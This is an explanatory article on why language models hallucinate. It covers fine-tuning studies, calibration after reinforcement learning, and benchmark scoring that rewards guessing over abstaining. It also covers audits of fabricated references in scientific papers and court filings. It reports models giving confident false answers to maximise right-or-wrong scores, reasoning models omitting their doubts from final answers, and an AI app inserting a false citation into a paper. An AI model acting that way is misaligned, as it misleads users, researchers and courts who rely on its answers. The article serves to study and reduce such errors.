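### How a correct example can teach guessing

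John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, discussed this problem in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder explains the argument using a training example that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo". If the model stored that title in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from what it has stored. If it didn't, the example still raises the probability of a definite title, so the model learns to name a film it has no record of.

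The same thing can happen with dates. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* gives the example of a model that has never seen the name John Estes and is trained to answer "1987" when asked when he was born. The answer is correct, but the model has no stored knowledge connecting the name to the year. When asked about another unfamiliar person, it can only apply the lesson that such a question calls for a plausible year.

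Training on "I don't know" answers carries the opposite risk. If the model has stored the film's title, this training teaches it to answer "I don't know" even when it could recall the facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They first measured what the model already knew, using simple factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. Thirty-six per cent of the facts were unknown.

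They then trained copies of the model, each on one category of facts, and tested them all on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the training examples, by which time the models had memorised them.

| Facts in the training examples | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
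|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The model trained on unknown facts ended up getting almost half of the highly known facts wrong. When half the training facts were known and half were unknown, accuracy on all test questions fell from 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes. Models memorised unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the damage came late in training, and stopping early avoided it. The damage also affected seven kinds of question that were not in the training examples, so learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to errors about who founded a company.

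### Guessing or forgetting

The models in these tests always gave an answer, so the experiment measured accuracy. Lower accuracy on known facts shows that a model can no longer recall some of them, which is different from learning to assert facts it never knew.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the two explanations. They reproduced the effect with newer models. As the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 learned 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93 per cent. Training on the known facts alone caused no such fall.

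Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it. They conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that have similar internal representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model place Milan there too.

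This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman's argument. The test covered only facts the model had known, so it could not show whether training made the model guess more about unfamiliar places. Kang and colleagues (2024), whom Gekhman and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They found that when a trained model is asked a question it can't answer, its response resembles those in its training examples for unfamiliar questions. If those examples gave definite answers, the model gives one too.

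Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to add new facts with much less forgetting. They saved a copy of the model after it had learned the question format, then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities as it learned the new facts. Accuracy on the old facts then fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. When no new facts were needed, they got a similar result by updating only the attention layers, which left the model able to learn the format but almost unable to store new facts.

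### Matching "I don't know" to the model's gaps

To teach a model to abstain by example, a developer has to find out what that model doesn't know and write examples to match. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method, R-Tuning. They asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They kept the correct answer in every example, but added "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. They then trained the model on these examples.

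Tests of R-Tuning measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with 100 as the best possible score. On general-knowledge subjects outside the training set, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary training. But on unfamiliar subjects in another test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1). R-Tuning's main version keeps the correct answer in the training data even for facts the model doesn't know, so it still trains the model to state them, with a warning attached.

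Gekhman and colleagues instead kept the mixture of half known and half unknown facts, but changed the answer to every unknown fact to "I don't know". The table, calculated from their results, shows what happened on the test questions.

| Training examples | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
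| Original answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the new labels reduced false answers by about 35 points and correct answers by about 7. Longer training no longer made the answers less accurate. The base model learned only from next-token prediction, while these examples were built from its own errors, much like the targets for the [IDK] token.

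The labels fit only the model they were made for, so a later model with different gaps would need new ones. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million responses to sort one dataset for one model. The more recent *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* avoids this sorting by applying "I don't know" labels to invented facts. The researchers first store these facts in a small removable add-on to the network, then train a second add-on to answer from whatever the first one contains. Afterwards they remove the invented facts and keep the second add-on, which must then work with the model's real knowledge. In their experiments, the skill of answering from stored facts transferred to that knowledge.

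### GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Besides example answers, post-training can use reinforcement learning, which trains the model with rewards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that this stage made GPT-4's confidence less accurate on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the probability it gave an answer and how often such answers were right rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

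Reinforcement learning made GPT-4's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy but left the accuracy about the same. Its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams was 73.7 per cent before this training and 74.0 per cent after it, although scores in some subjects rose or fell by around ten points.

Smaller models show similar changes. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning with a conventional reward model raised the calibration error of Qwen 2.5 7B from 42.9 to 51.2 per cent on one set of school mathematics problems, and from 20.8 to 23.2 per cent on another. The model's accuracy also fell on both sets, so the training seems to have harmed more than its calibration.

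Multiple-choice questions make calibration easy to measure, because researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. One of the letters is always right, and none of them means "I don't know". The calibration plots therefore can't show whether GPT-4 would abstain from a question it couldn't answer, or how it would distribute its probability over 365 birthdays or the countless titles a reference might have. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, but noted that measuring calibration in longer answers was still an open problem.

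Some loss of calibration is harmless, because the pretraining bounds imply that a model must become miscalibrated, in the sense used in those bounds, to stop inventing facts.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, with p greater than 0:

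- Answering earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points on average.
- Abstaining earns 0 points, which is less than p.

If a test gives points only for correct answers, guessing a random birthday scores better on average than abstaining, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers compare models by these scores and choose data and training methods that raise them, so the scores can influence a model even if it never trains on the test questions.

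Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations, so WildBench may also reward guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models received the questions alone in one run, and in the other they also received instructions that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

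| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When told to guess, it answered about another 62 per cent of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right.

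### How large a penalty should be

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Some entrance exams in India do this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention earns 0, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, we set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

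L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if the model is 60% sure and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for wrong answers at a confidence threshold of 0.75. This is a misprint, since the penalty should be 0.75/0.25 = 3, as it is in the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 2, guessing would be worthwhile for a model that was only 67 per cent sure.

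A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Penalties of this kind are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the prompt, and doing so in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. If the prompt omits the penalty, a model cannot determine whether a 60 per cent chance of being right is high enough to justify answering.

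### A consistency check under different scoring rules

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring affects how useful a method for reducing hallucinations appears. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the software kept the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

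In the table, each cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
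| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score with no penalty is accuracy, and the difference between the first two columns of scores gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of all questions but also lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it.

The check raised every score when the prompt stated the scoring. When the prompt said there was no penalty, however, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Choosing the better answer is unlikely to lower accuracy, so the no-penalty column doesn't show that a method based on abstaining would raise accuracy. The check also helped every model when wrong answers carried a penalty that the prompt didn't mention, so the penalty alone was enough to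 make the check worthwhile.

Telling the models how they would be scored also helped, because they adjusted to it. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess, so it had been declining some questions it could answer. But the models adjusted too little when the penalty for errors was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

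### Reasoning training and abstention

The scoring argument also applies to rewards in training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems typically rewards only a correct final answer, so a model that abstains gets no more reward than one that answers wrongly.

*AbstentionBench*, a benchmark from Meta, offers some evidence that this matters. It contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary assistants they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24 per cent less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their additional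 training, and often made up the missing information.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3, models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and on preferred responses mostly improved abstention, although example answers made it worse for questions with missing information. The final stage, which gave rewards for answers that software could check, reduced abstention. The researchers suspect the clear-cut reward caused this, but they did not train a comparison model with a reward for abstaining.

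Giving a reasoning model more tokens to think with made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

These results are from models released in 2024 and 2025. A small model judged the responses and was 88 per cent accurate on a sample checked by hand. Most of the questions also have no definite answer, whereas a question about someone's birthday does, so a model could learn to notice when a question leaves out a weight it needs and still invent a birthday.

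### Why a model can know more and still guess more

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests recall and guessing together, with 6,000 questions in six broad fields. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions.
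- **The index** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1.

The hallucination rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, not the share of its answers that are false. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) gave 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

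Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 24 wrong and abstains from 16. The second gets 20 right and 8 wrong and abstains from 72. The first has three times the accuracy but also gives three times as many wrong answers, so both models are wrong in 29 per cent of the answers they give. Their hallucination rates, calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, are 60 per cent (24/40) for the first and 10 per cent (8/80) for the second.

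Slightly earlier results show how far the measures can differ. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis found, 67 per cent, and an index of 43. It must therefore have answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and abstained from or only partly answered the other 9 per cent, which makes its hallucination rate about 73 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent. It is a very small model, so it must hardly ever give a wrong answer to the many questions it can't answer.

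More knowledge may even encourage guessing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name partly suppressed the default refusal, even when the model hadn't stored the requested fact. A model that has learned more will recognise more names, including some people's names for which it lacks the particular date or title. These studies didn't test this explanation on the newest models, and the low rates of the two Gemini models suggest that training can prevent such guessing.

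Overall performance has improved. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test was new, only four of 40 models had an index above zero, and the highest was 13. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable, but the gain is large.

### Objections to the scoring explanation

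Users may prefer a model that answers, so a chatbot that often says "I don't know" could lose customers to one that always gives a date, whatever the tests reward. People who rate responses for training may also prefer answers, since a false birthday looks as helpful as a true one to someone who doesn't check it. AI Engineer, in its account of a talk at its 2026 conference, acknowledges that training on preferences can reward persuasive errors. It also notes that such training doesn't necessarily increase hallucination, since OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, hallucinated less than the GPT-3 model it came from.

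Kalai and colleagues do not measure what users prefer, but they reply that the value of an answer depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong load limit for a lift could be dangerous. A model that can adjust to a stated penalty for errors could guess about the acronym and abstain on the load limit. This would help a company that wants both behaviors, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure to answer. If raters reward unverified answers, their ratings create the same incentive to guess as a test without penalties, so the objection extends the scoring argument more than it contradicts it.

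A harder problem is that users seldom say how sure they want a model to be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated scoring are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. Tests could instead apply suitable penalties without stating them, but their makers would have to agree on how bad each error is.

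Developers could also penalise false answers in their own training without waiting for public tests to change. GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions and the low rates of the Gemini 4 models show that companies can do this under the present system. Kalai and colleagues would answer that such a model scores worse in the comparisons that get the most attention, as GPT-5-mini did against o4-mini. Scoring is therefore a plausible obstacle, but the *Nature* experiment compared methods applied to finished models. It did not train the same model under two scoring rules, which would directly test how much of the guessing comes from the scores.

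Kalai and colleagues argue that the dispute would still matter if models had better recall or retrieval, because some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a made-up date would still be the best response to such a question.

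## Outside checking, and false references that reach print

Nothing in pretraining or generation checks a finished reference against a catalogue of real publications, but a person or a program can do so afterwards. The check has to use a record outside the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written, and these contained more false citations. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such cases, records a $5,000 penalty for the lawyers and their firm.

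### The parts of a citation check

Take the invented honeybee article by M. Keller, "Landmark learning in honeybees", supposedly in *Animal Behaviour* in 2006. Suppose a student's essay cites it for the claim that bees remember a landmark for several days. A complete check has three steps:

1. Search for the title in a catalogue such as Google Scholar, or look up the DOI if the reference gives one.
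2. Compare each field of the reference with the catalogue's record.
3. Read the article and confirm that it supports the claim.

Here the search would find no such article. That is strong evidence that the reference was invented, but not proof, because no catalogue is complete. Other references lead to a real article but give the wrong co-authors or year, as most of GPT-4.1's did in Niimi's test. A reference can also be right in every field when the article doesn't support the claim, for example if it reports that bees forget landmarks overnight. Only someone who read the article would notice that problem.

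Software can do much of the work of checking citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and had it look for errors in 1,300 excerpts containing legal citations. Most of the excerpts came from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and the researchers inserted five kinds of error.

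| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with a different name | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The quoted words are not in the decision | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The decision does not support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 18.2% |

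Free legal databases often leave out the official page numbers, so GPT-5 usually had nothing to compare the briefs' page numbers with. It also found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. The percentages do not show how often it flagged a correct citation.

### From recall to copying

In retrieval, software searches for documents and adds them to the model's context before the model writes its answer. In the honeybee example, a reference took 79 bits to specify because the model had stored no particular article. If the context contains the catalogue record of a real article, the model can copy the surname, title and page numbers from it, and each of those tokens becomes highly probable. The model still predicts one token at a time, but how often the article appeared in the training text no longer matters much.

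A model that uses retrieval can still get references wrong. If the search misses the right article, the model may write a reference from memory or use an article on a related subject. It may also copy a reference perfectly but attach it to a claim that the article doesn't support. This error is harder to notice than an invented article, because the reference passes the first two steps of the check.

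Legal research tools have these problems in practice. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. That range covers hallucinations in general, so it doesn't separate invented cases from misdescriptions of real ones.

### Searching a model's own training text

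In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched a model's training text for answers to a large set of trivia questions, rather than the outside documents that retrieval normally uses. The model was Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters and whose training text is public. They searched by keyword and by meaning, and used a second language model to check whether any document contained the answer to each question. Its results agreed with those of human annotators 82.8 per cent of the time. In the final test set, 10,672 questions had an answer in the training text and 594 did not.

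Developers often class a fact as unknown to a model if the model keeps getting it wrong. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7 per cent of the questions that one such method classed as unanswerable had an answer in Pythia's training text. This fits the evidence that models need to see a fact many times before they can recall it.

Their own system fetches the ten most similar passages from the training text. A trained copy of Pythia checks whether a passage contains enough information, and another copy answers from the first suitable one. If none is suitable, the system outputs "I don't know". In the table, recall counts only the answerable questions, and the last column is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

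| Method | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt allowing "I don't know", no search | 30.3 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| R-Tuning, no search | 39.1 | 41.2 | 40.1 |
| Search, ordinary Pythia answers, no relevance check | 38.9 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Search, trained copy answers, no relevance check | 24.1 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Full system | 62.8 | 54.9 | 58.6 |

Search alone raised ordinary Pythia's combined score from 30.8 to 40.0. With the trained answering copy but no relevance check, the score fell to 19.7, lower than without search. That copy had trained only on passages that contained the answer, so it treated every passage as if it contained the answer.

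By a rough count from the percentages, R-Tuning declined only about ten of the 11,266 questions. The full system declined about 1,950, over three times as many as it should have, and more than a third of the answers it gave were still marked wrong. Some of those may have been correct but worded differently, since the scoring required an exact match.

Better searching would help, but only partly. When the researchers supplied a suitable document from the training text for every answerable question, the combined score rose to 68.3. Pythia dates from 2023, and newer models are probably much better at finding an answer in a passage. But the experiment separates failed searches from misread documents, two sources of error that users of a search-based chatbot can't easily tell apart.

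### An audit of ten models without search

How often models invent references from memory depends partly on what counts as an invention. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized commercial models, on topics in engineering, medicine, climate science and AI. Software looked up each reference in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

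This threshold gives some odd results. Suppose a real title has 12 different words and the model leaves off a six-word subtitle. The title earns 30 points, so even with the right authors and year, the reference scores 70 and counts as hallucinated. But a reference with the right title and year and completely false authors scores 80 and counts as real.

With a threshold of 65, the rates run from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate drops to 22.8. This lower threshold better indicates whether the cited work exists, because a separate web search check confirmed 71 of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79. Of all the references Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3 per cent fell in that range, and only 6 per cent had no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication.

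Models did worse when asked for recent papers (74.1 per cent hallucinated) than for seminal ones (55.0 per cent). Both figures are well above the overall rate of about 42 per cent, probably because some prompts supplied a list of papers and told the model to choose five, which requires copying rather than recall. If so, the headline rates understate how often these models fail from memory, at least by Naser's strict definition.

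Agreement between models was a good sign that a work exists. Titles that only one model gave matched a real publication 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for titles from two models and 95.6 per cent for titles from three or more. Giving one model the same prompt three times worked nearly as well. Titles that appeared once matched 28.6 per cent of the time, and titles that appeared at least twice matched 88.9 per cent of the time. Like the three false birthdays, invented references tend to change from one attempt to the next.

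These figures may be too favourable, because models choosing from the same supplied list would tend to agree on real papers. The filter also discards real but obscure papers that only one model can recall, so what remains would lean even further towards famous work than the models already do. The real papers the models cited had a median of roughly 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields. A title that three models agree on may still come with the wrong authors or be irrelevant to the claim.

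Naser also concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, since none appeared in 3,030 control responses. But the control prompts told the models not to cite anything, so this is weak evidence. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* describes a case that counts against Naser's conclusion. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University was using an AI app to polish a paper when the app inserted a false citation, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

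### 111 million references in published work

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many such references reach the scientific literature. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint collections and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Their software first searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1 per cent of the titles. A language model removed references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which the software then searched for again. Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They called a reference unmatched if no search found it.

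An unmatched reference may still be real, because people misspell titles and databases have gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall rate of hallucinated references instead of trying to identify individual ones. The unmatched rate had been fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they treated any later excess over that level as hallucinated. For example, if 0.5 per cent of references were unmatched before and 0.9 per cent afterwards, the estimate would be 0.4 per cent.

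| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated hallucination rate, August 2025 | Estimated false references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

For 2025 as a whole, the estimate is 146,932 false references, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December.

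The method misses many errors because it looks only for titles that don't exist, so a real title with invented co-authors passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so a false reference can pass once enough authors have copied it. However, any increase in ordinary mistakes since 2022 would inflate the estimate. The evidence linking false references to AI is their timing and a moderate correlation (0.44) across arXiv's subfields between false references and signs of AI-assisted writing.

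Most affected papers contain only a few false references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Authors probably accept a mostly correct list from a chatbot without checking every entry.

Less experienced authors are more likely to publish false references. Zhao and colleagues compared affected papers with similar papers from the same time and field. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62.1 per cent less before 2023 than last authors on the similar papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27.4 per cent. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of false references than large teams.

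Author names in the false references were less likely than those in real references to belong to any known researcher. When they did, that researcher had on average 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than authors in comparable real references, so the false credit tends to go to researchers who are already well recognised. We would expect this from a model that starts with a familiar surname and fits a title to it.

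Existing safeguards catch only some of the errors. An estimated 78.8 per cent of false references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained. Google Scholar now has entries for some false references because other papers cite them. An entry there does not show that the article exists, so a checker has to find the article itself.

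### Why two audits of medical papers differ

Topaz later led an audit, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, of 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were false. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected articles.

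Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the *Lancet* audit's total for more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each study could detect. As Practical Neurology reports, the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented article will often have none. The audit estimated how many of the flagged references were false, but not how many false ones it had missed, so its total is best read as a minimum. It also could not determine the cause, and lists fraudulent paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI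 as possibilities. Still, both studies found the steepest rise from mid-2024.

AI researchers also publish false references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that each cited at least one nonexistent work. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes an analysis in which 66 of 100 false references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, were complete fabrications. That share is far higher than the 6 per cent in Naser's audit, probably because readers looking for fakes notice a nonexistent article more easily than a real one with a wrong detail.

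### Court cases

Courts provide the other large public record. Since 2023, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has kept a database of decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

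The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin as saying that legal citations are easy for AI to imitate because they always follow the same format. It also describes an American lawyer whose clerk had found false quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

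Looking up a case's name would catch only some of the AI errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors. Fifty-three per cent were nonexistent cases, 26 per cent misrepresented real ones, and 20 per cent were false quotations.

The growth may have stopped. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. According to Legal Reader, Charlotin's database contained 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, more than the 526 from all of 2025. Both can be true if cases peaked in the first quarter. We can't yet be sure of a lasting decline, because recent decisions may take time to reach the database.

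The database is also crowd-sourced and incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and that most decisions of American state trial courts never appear online.

### What the counts measure

A case enters the database only if someone used AI to write a filing, the draft contained an error, nobody corrected it, and a court noticed and wrote about it. The following hypothetical figures show how the number of cases can rise while the model improves.

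| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Drafts containing a false citation | 20% | 10% |
| Of those, filed without correction | 25% | 25% |
| Of those, recorded in the database | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 600 |

The model's error rate halves, but recorded cases rise sixfold because more people use AI and courts get better at spotting the errors. Recorded cases could likewise fall because lawyers check more carefully, even if models don't invent less.

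To measure a model's error rate, researchers have to count its correct citations as well as its false ones. Liu and colleagues did this by giving about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checking more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the error rate rose again with GPT-5.1, which hallucinated 6.57 per cent of its citations. Over roughly the same period, recorded court cases involving false citations rose from a handful to more than a thousand, so changes in the error rate cannot explain most of that growth.

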